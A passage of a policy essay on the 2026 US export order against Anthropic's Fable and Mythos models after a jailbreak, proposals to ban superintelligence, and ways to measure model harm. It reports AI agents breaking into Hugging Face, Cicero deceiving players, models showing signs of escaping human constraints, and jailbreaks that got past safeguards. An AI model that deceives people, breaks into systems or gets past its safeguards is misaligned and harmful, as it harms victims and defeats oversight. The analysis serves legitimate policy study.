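The comparison shows that Amazon's findings were ordinary, but the jailbreak might still have revealed something worse, since Amazon had had the model for only two days. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos describes the worst case. Fable could write a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real, but only the Mythos models could turn one into a complete attack that runs without human help. The danger was that somebody would find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole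 class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had found one, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable's original and later safeguards, and according to Anthropic they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the department, whose export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reports. Perhaps CAISI formed its opinion of the safeguards only after the order, or perhaps officials thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

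### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 could go to a list of "trusted partners". The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not mention any change for Fable. The more dangerous model therefore returned first, which makes sense because only government-approved organisations could use it.

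Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. DW lists three conditions from his letter: Anthropic must look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

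Anthropic published four commitments of its own:

- to give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and tell the government about them;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

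It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

The technical fix was a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration, so the fix probably changed little about what a hacker could get from Anthropic. The government gained more from the promise of early access to future models, access it otherwise had no power to demand.

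### Is an answer from a chatbot an export?

Export law mostly works through public lists of goods, software and technology that need a licence. The Commerce Department can also tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for something, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Those letters usually concerned particular customers. A letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

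Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers that Lutnick cited. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about those services, but it knows of no precedent for restricting every foreign person on that basis, whatever their country or purpose.

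A larger difficulty is that Anthropic had not sent anybody a model. The government relied on the idea of a deemed export, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order could therefore apply to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. But it is unclear what, if anything, a company releases when it lets someone type questions to a model that runs on the company's own servers.

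The weights would be the most natural candidate, as Rozenshtein says, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. The models' answers are another possibility, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Some answers about hacking might qualify, but the order covered every use of both models, including requests for things like soup recipes, which would not.

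The remaining possibility is that access itself counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the department's own rules contradict this, since in 2016 it explained that "potential access" to a technology is not a release. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of cloud software as not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

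The government could reply that access to a model can be nearly as useful as possessing it. A foreign laboratory can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. A foreign agency might also ask the model directly for what it needs. Just Security gives the example of someone in a restricted country who gets a model to write code for a missile guidance system.

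These are good reasons for Congress to regulate access, but they don't show that it has done so. The Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing a program's human-readable source code from the version a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this with a lot of work, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes the runnable version.

Lawyers disagreed about how a case would end. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", and Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, found the government's argument persuasive. But Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because American courts have treated published code as speech.

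Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case once the models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government therefore keeps a power that no court has tested. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't submit their models for review.

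### Notice, evidence and equal treatment

Anthropic does not object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable. Anthropic objected to the procedure, because the letter gave no details of the danger and by that evening the company had received only verbal evidence.

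Four members of the House, two from each party, raised similar concerns with Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade the department to lift the order, and whether it had judged every model by the same standard. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act. Kessler answered in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not require one.

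The administration found it hardest to justify treating these two models differently from other companies' models. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That could justify special treatment for Mythos 5, but it is a weaker reason to restrict Fable if GPT-5.5 could do everything in Amazon's report. The government had also published no threshold, so outsiders could not check whether Fable exceeded one. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim's objection that the order rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

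The lack of a standard also made it easy to suspect that the government was acting on a grudge. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, but other people on the government's side spoke about Anthropic's manner as much as about the danger. One complained of a "lack of seriousness", and another told Axios that a change of attitude might solve the problem, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". The inspectors Ayres and Braithwaite describe also become harsher when a firm won't cooperate, but they first send a warning letter and give the firm time to consider it.

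### The defenders' complaint

Defenders and attackers use the same skill to find security flaws. Stamos organised an open letter against the order, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 signatories from the security profession within four days. They argued that the shutdown took the best tools from defenders while attackers kept using Chinese models. They also feared that a company expecting punishment for a model that can find flaws might train its next model not to look for them.

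Moussouris predicted that any fix would make Fable less useful to defenders, and she was right. Anthropic admits that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, writes that in one release of the Firefox browser his colleagues fixed 271 bugs that an earlier Mythos model had found. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had repaired 97 of them. Krikorian takes these figures as evidence of how much good the models do. They also suggest that a short interruption did limited damage, because about 1,500 reported flaws were still waiting to be repaired, and Krikorian himself says that the scarce resource is the capacity to sort and patch them. An interruption would have hurt companies like Mozilla more,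 because they could fix bugs almost as fast as the model found them.

### Why officials might not wait

Someone broke through Fable's safeguards within two days of its release, even though Anthropic, the US and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them beforehand. That Friday, officials could not know whether the jailbreak was of little consequence or the first step towards a universal one. Anthropic was telling them not to worry, but it had a great deal of money at stake and had warned for months that Mythos was too dangerous for the public.

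In these circumstances, wrongly leaving a model running can do far more harm than wrongly stopping one. Officials can restore a harmless model the following week. If they leave a dangerous one running, a foreign agency may use it to find flaws in banks or power stations, and nobody can take that knowledge back. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, thinks critics dismiss this argument too easily, because a government that waits for proof may act too late to matter. Loveless likewise recommends stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later.

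Suppose, for illustration, that each day without the models cost their users and Anthropic $20 million, and that a serious attack would cost $10 billion. A day's pause would be worthwhile if it prevented at least a one in 500 chance of such an attack. A frightened official might have put the risk that high on Friday evening. But Anthropic was already saying that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, and government testers could have checked this within a day or two by giving GPT-5.5 the same tasks. Once they had, their estimate of the risk prevented by a pause should have fallen sharply, while the daily cost stayed the same.

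Fable was also a hosted model, so officials had more time to act than they would have had with published weights. They could have switched it off just as completely on Monday as on Friday, and the only risk in waiting was what people might learn from it over the weekend. The case for speed therefore supports an order that lapses after a few days unless testers find something worse, but not making the public wait until July.

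### Applying the proportionality test

American courts don't apply the four questions from *Shvidler* to export controls, but the questions help to show which parts of this order were reasonable and which were not.

The aim of keeping a powerful means of attack from hostile intelligence services is easily important enough to justify limiting what a company may sell.

The connection between the order and its aim is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable. If an overseas partner might pass Mythos to China, restricting foreign access directly addresses that risk. For Fable, the order withheld abilities that foreigners could still get from GPT-5.5 and anyone could get from Kimi K2.7. Even so, the test requires only a rational connection, and the possibility of a worse jailbreak probably provides one.

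The order does worst on whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough. Several were available.

| Milder measure | Who would have kept access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove suspect partners from Glasswing | All Fable users and the other partners | Does nothing about the jailbreak |
| Make Fable's classifiers stricter | Everyone, with more refusals | Takes time, and a new jailbreak may follow |
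| Block users in listed countries | Everyone else | Users can disguise where they are |
| Suspend Fable but exempt Mythos partners and Anthropic's staff | The organisations best able to use the models for defence | The public still loses Fable |
| Release the model in stages | Vetted partners first, then the public | Works only before the launch |

ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* points out that a block by country would have been much easier to apply than a rule about nationality. It would also have matched the countries named in the regulation, but it would have added little because Anthropic already blocked access from China. A staged release would have been better. OpenAI accepted one for GPT-5.6 later in June at the government's request, and no customer lost anything they already had. The government knew Fable was coming and could have asked for the same.

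By 12 June it was too late for that, and officials would say that they had tried persuasion and failed. If Anthropic was refusing to act, requesting stricter classifiers was not a workable alternative. But the fourth measure in the table needed no more cooperation from Anthropic than the actual order did. Lutnick adopted much of it two weeks later, when he exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees. He could have included those exemptions in the first letter, so that vetted defenders kept their tools and Anthropic's foreign engineers could help with the repair. The order was therefore harsher than necessary, even if everything Sacks wrote is true.

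Lutnick was not solely responsible for the harshness. His letter restricted only foreigners, and Anthropic decided it had to disconnect Americans too. Reddie says a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But officials either knew on Friday that the company could not separate its users by nationality or could have found out by asking.

The restriction did modest harm to most users. They lost a model that had been available to them for three days, and they could go back to the one they had used the week before. Anthropic lost more, because it was preparing to go public and its competitors kept selling their models.

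The harm to the United States may last longest. Lawfare describes a loss of trust among foreign customers that will be hard to repair, and notes that the Japanese company Sakana soon advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to "control their fate" by using open-weight models, which the Commerce Department cannot switch off by sending a letter.

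## What is proposed for models that could threaten whole societies?

The US government acted against Fable and Mythos only after Anthropic had built them. Some people want governments to ban companies from building the most dangerous models, and to enforce the ban with prison sentences, international inspectors or even attacks on data centres. They worry mainly about superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental work and that nobody may be able to control. No government has yet adopted any of these measures.

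### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Their announcement cited the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence in the United States. Under its two definitions, a system is superintelligent if it outperforms people at mental work in most fields or tasks, or if it could plan to destroy or disempower humanity and succeed (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, set the bar lower, at systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks.

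Whether a model counts as superintelligent would depend largely on which humans a court compared it with. Leading models already do better than an average adult at most tasks that involve only reading and writing, so a prosecutor could argue that superintelligence has arrived. Showing that a model beats the best specialists in most fields would be harder.

The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design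 nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside the company that made it.

This part of the bill covers models that exist now. The sponsors said in a press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. Reason treats that as an embarrassing admission, but the sponsors may intend the bill to cover current models. Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let AI companies build more advanced products if they admit they are losing control.

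The trait of deceiving humans is harder to defend because it is so common. Cicero, an AI system Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, misled some of its human opponents, but hardly anyone thinks it was on the way to destroying humanity. A court might exclude Cicero by insisting on the words "could lead to", but a developer would have to risk prison to find out.

A separate rule would pause development of any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Stan reports that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A later Congress could therefore prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to pay for the staff. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development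 and get approval before release.

The ban on precursors would leave the department very few models it could lawfully approve, because nearly any model large enough to need a charter can deceive people or help with AI research.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violations of the bill could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial risk. An engineer who trained a model despite suspecting that it might learn to hack could be guilty even if the model never harmed anyone.

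In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. This would leave most existing systems alone, but the bill would have to define recursive self-improvement, and according to Reason the original bill uses the term once without defining it. Ordinary coding assistants speed up AI research a little. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help. Congress would have to decide whether doubling the pace is too much.

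### Who supports the bill, and who doesn't

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The bill had little chance of passing in September, when Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) points out that strong AI legislation would still need President Trump's signature.

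ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical uses. Some of the most useful scientific systems are small. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped its makers win a Nobel Prize, used less than a thousandth of the computing power at which the pause begins. But researchers now also rely on large general models, and the bill would stop companies from developing better ones until the pause ended.

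A more damaging objection is that the ban would bind only one country. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral. He does support some government action: he told the Senate in 2023 that America needs an AI agency, and he thinks a pause of some years may be necessary. Sanders has called for an immediate "global PAUSE", which an American statute can't impose. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek international agreements, but the American pause would not depend on them.

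How much a unilateral pause would set the United States back depends on the size of its lead. Trump told the United Nations in September that the country was ahead of China "by a lot". If so, it could pause briefly and still be ahead. A permanent ban would eventually erase any lead unless China accepted one too.

### A treaty that limits training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, has drafted an international agreement to restrict AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs between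 10^22 and 10^24 would be legal but monitored.

Llama 3.1 70B, the open-weight model that had memorised a Harry Potter novel, took about six times as much computation to train as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train another one of that size.

The draft relies on large training runs needing many specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move the chips to a declared facility, where inspectors could check how they were used. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed would need about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. The rule would not affect a hobbyist with one or two chips, but a company would find it hard to hide the thousands it needs to train a large model in a few months.

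Limits on chips gradually stop working if researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify, such as research on spreading one training run over many small sites. This research ban is the most intrusive part of the treaty. Counting chips would not reveal a better training method, which may exist only in someone's notebook, so the draft relies on interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary spying.

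The coalition would set up a technical body to collect this information, and members could demand an inspection of a suspicious site. If there were credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined, members could begin with trade restrictions and go as far as sabotaging or destroying its data centres. They would have to minimise harm to civilians. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had already argued in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

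Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it in 2025. They admitted that governments lacked the political will, and that further progress in AI, which has now continued for another year, could make the agreement less effective.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), proposes a way for rival states to restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power could safely let another build superintelligence first, because the builder could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Each state therefore has a reason to sabotage any rival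 project that gets too close to superintelligence, and a state that knows this should hold back.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and describe an escalating series of steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly spoil the training, so that the model turns out worse than expected.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
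4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The authors consider physical attacks probably unnecessary, because the earlier steps should be enough. To keep a crisis from spreading, they recommend that states explain in advance what they would do at each step, build data centres far from cities and let each other see more of their projects. (Three months after the paper came out, Wang joined Meta to lead its new superintelligence laboratory, the sort of project the strategy would put at risk.)

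The comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness, because mutual assured destruction has a state retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Under this proposal, a state would attack first because it suspects that a rival's AI model is about to become too capable. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that spies would see the decisive moment coming or that an attack would delay a rival for long. The attack would also have to come before training ended, since afterwards the rival could copy the finished weights to other sites.

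Past sabotage of nuclear programmes gives some support to both sides. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, but Iran soon replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding its secret weapons programme. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States do.

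### How the law treats nuclear and biological weapons

Laws against weapons of mass destruction normally apply before anyone has been harmed. Under American law, anyone who knowingly helps to develop an atomic weapon, or possesses one, faces at least 25 years in prison. Developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon carries a sentence of up to life. The Sanders and Casar bill sets a lower maximum sentence than either of these laws, but it applies to people who were only reckless.

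Nobody needs an atomic bomb for ordinary purposes, so banning private possession deprives the public of nothing useful. Inspectors can also measure the ingredients. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which somebody could make a bomb. Training compute is the nearest equivalent for AI, but it is a much worse guide to danger because 10^24 operations will probably produce a far more capable model in ten years' time, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will make about the same bomb.

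Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because the same microbe can go into a weapon or a vaccine. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 therefore forbids countries from holding agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. American law applies a similar test to individuals and punishes violations with up to ten years in prison. Legislators could similarly ask whether an AI developer has a legitimate reason to give a model a dangerous ability. This test would allow a company to train a model to find flaws in its own software, which a flat ban on models that can hack would prohibit.

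The convention also shows that a ban without inspectors can be broken in secret. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a hidden biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. This supports MIRI's emphasis on verification. AI chips should be easier to track than microbes, which a laboratory can grow from a single vial.

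| Proposal or law | What triggers a response | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar bill | A banned trait, or work on a large model during the pause | The new department, prosecutors and courts | Proof of the trait and at least recklessness; no harm needed |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above the limit, banned research or an attempt at superintelligence | The coalition and its members | Chip monitoring, inspections and intelligence |
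| Deterrence by sabotage | A rival's project that seems close to dominance or loss of control | Each state alone | Whatever its own leaders find convincing |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Diversion of nuclear material to weapons | The IAEA's board, then the UN Security Council | Inspections and accounts of material |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Agents held without a peaceful reason | The Security Council, after a complaint | Evidence from the country that complains |

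A person accused under the Sanders and Casar bill would have the ordinary protections of a criminal trial, but a country that another state suspected of building superintelligence might have no hearing before somebody attacked its data centres.

### The danger of war

MIRI answers the charge that its proposal risks war by arguing that an unchecked race to superintelligence is even more likely to kill everyone. The proposal's supporters also expect monitoring to make force rarely necessary, since countries that can check on each other have less reason to panic.

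If a strike on a data centre carries a 1 per cent risk of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, its expected toll is one million deaths. If superintelligence would kill all eight billion people alive, the strike is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of that by more than one in 8,000. Few people who take the danger seriously would estimate a smaller reduction.

By this calculation, even a tiny probability of human extinction seems to justify almost any response, so proportionality does little to restrain governments. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The United States invaded the next year and found no active programme. Leaders willing to act on a one in 8,000 chance would make many more such mistakes, and each mistaken strike would risk nuclear war.

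That is a good reason to prefer a treaty with inspectors over deterrence based on each country's private suspicions. It is also a reason to leave bombing out of the treaty, though MIRI would answer that a country determined to build superintelligence might ignore anything milder.

### Power in a few hands

All these proposals would strengthen governments that are already powerful. A department that grants charters could refuse one to a company that had annoyed the president, and some people suspected that the order against Fable was issued for that reason. The treaty would leave the United States and China leading the body that inspects everyone else's chips. Many countries already resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five states as nuclear powers, and Indian officials have called that system "nuclear apartheid". Trump also objects, although his country would do much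 of the inspecting. Roll Call reports that he told the United Nations he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Proponents answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than any inspectorate would. Sanders says that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" must not write their own rules. MIRI's treaty would also be fairer in one respect than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Under MIRI's treaty, the two leading countries would have to accept the same limits on training as everyone else.

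This is a good answer if superintelligence is near. If it is not, the new powers would remain without the danger meant to justify them. A sensible safeguard would be to make the department's emergency powers and the treaty's limits expire after a few years unless legislators renewed them.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

None of the international proposals can work without the United States and China, and in autumn 2026 both governments became more willing to talk. In September, just before President Xi Jinping visited him in Washington, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders urged Trump that week to seek a joint ban. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the US instead announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

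An incident channel, through which governments can quickly explain AI accidents to each other, is a modest but useful measure. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's computers, a quick explanation might keep the Chinese government from treating it as an attack.

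The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*), but he gave no details. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

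The two countries had affirmed something similar in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden said that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more decisions, but both governments published the 2024 affirmation.

Chinese officials may be more worried than these cautious phrases suggest. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Neither the American nor the Chinese president has publicly offered to let the other country's inspectors into a data centre.

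## How can the severity of a model's harm be measured?

Any court or regulator that wants to respond in proportion to harm needs to know which models to worry about, as would an inspector in a data centre. Officials can count some kinds of harm after they happen. To act earlier, they have to estimate the danger, based on how much computation went into a model, tests of what it can do, or how easily people get past its safeguards.

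### Counting the damage

Counting harm is most reliable for copyright infringement. The lawyers who settled the case against Anthropic could list roughly 482,000 books and agree a price for each. Counting is less reliable for abuse imagery, because the Internet Watch Foundation can count only the videos it finds. Figures on cybercrime often cover the attackers but not the victims. In June 2026 Anthropic analysed 832 accounts whose owners had misused AI for hacking. Of these, 560 had used it to prepare an attack, for example by writing malware, and 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had broken into. The share Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months of the study to 56 per cent in the next six.

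These figures are worrying, but they cover only people whom Anthropic caught, and they don't measure what anyone lost. Part of the rise may come from better detection. Nobody can produce even these limited figures for an open-weight model, because the developer has no accounts to examine.

A count also comes too late for the worst harms, and a count of zero is weak evidence that models are safe. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic had been 20 per cent in each of the four years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The world would have had a 41 per cent chance of getting through those years without one (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Models have improved so much in that time that the early years are a poor guide to the next year.

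### Compared with what?

Even an accurate count of the harm involving a model includes harm that would have happened without it. For example, a burglar who asks a chatbot how to pick a lock could have watched a video instead. Marginal risk excludes that harm. It is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. Expected harm is the probability of a bad event multiplied by its size.

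Suppose a gang with ordinary hacking tools has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a hospital and doing $50 million of damage, so the expected harm is $5 million. If a new model raises the chance to 14 per cent, the expected harm rises to $7 million, and the model's marginal risk is $2 million. But if a rival company's model had already raised the chance to 14 per cent the month before, the new model's marginal risk is zero. The gang is equally dangerous in both cases, but the baseline, meaning the tools it already had, is different.

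The argument over the June 2026 order centred on marginal risk, because eight other models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable. Anthropic also uses marginal risk to decide what Fable's classifiers should block. The classifiers are meant to stop Fable finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Anthropic is much less concerned about flaws that many models can find, because defenders also need to find those to repair them.

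Under a rule like this, the range of permitted help grows whenever a competitor catches up. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading Western developers, gives a good reason to let the baseline move: a hacking ability that is advanced today may later be common in defensive work. But small increases can add up to a large one. If ten developers in turn release models that each make the chance of a successful attack 10% higher than the previous model did, the chance becomes about 2.6 times as high, and every developer can truthfully say that its model made little difference.

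A fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2022, would show the total rise in harm since then. But it would also lead regulators to restrict one company's model for help that anyone can get from a free download. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) leaves open which baseline to use. A moving baseline, which is updated as new tools become available, seems right for a decision about one model, since withholding that model can prevent only the harm it adds. A government writing rules for all developers at once can prevent the whole rise, so it should use a fixed baseline.

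The baseline also has to reflect what an attacker can actually use. An open-weight model that is only as capable as a closed competitor may still add risk, because the competitor's developer can refuse requests and ban accounts.

### Counting operations

The EU and California begin with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends this choice mainly because compute correlates with ability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink in a regular way as its training compute grows, a pattern known as scaling laws, and models that make fewer errors can usually do more. Compute is also easy to measure. A developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a hacking test requires a model to test. A cloud company can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets,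 and because computation is expensive, a threshold exempts most small companies.

The number of operations used to train a model can be estimated from the chips. Nvidia's A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would therefore take 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week. Chips reach perhaps 40 per cent of their top speed during training, so a developer would need about 10,000 of them for three months.

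An engineer can also estimate the amount of computation used in training from the model's number of weights and the size of its training data. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the data, the computer does about six operations per weight, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little under the EU's threshold.

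Regulators must also decide which stages of training to count. The EU includes later stages such as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further for particular tasks. Heim and Koessler would count only the large initial run, because the scaling laws describe that run and fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total. This advice is now outdated, because developers devote a lot of compute to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. In July 2025, xAI described the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as similar in scale to the initial training. Heim and Koessler themselves cited estimates in 2024 that improvements after the initial run could help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20.

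Better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed compute threshold. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance was halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, after 27 months a model trained with 10^25 operations would match one that needed 10^26 at the start. The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete for reasons like this. Heim and Koessler reply that the change is gradual, which gives regulators time to update the threshold.

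Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, is harder to allow for because it can improve a model suddenly and with little computation. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model. One with 32 billion weights beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and coding. The extra training took so little computation that a count of training operations would barely distinguish the improved models from the originals.

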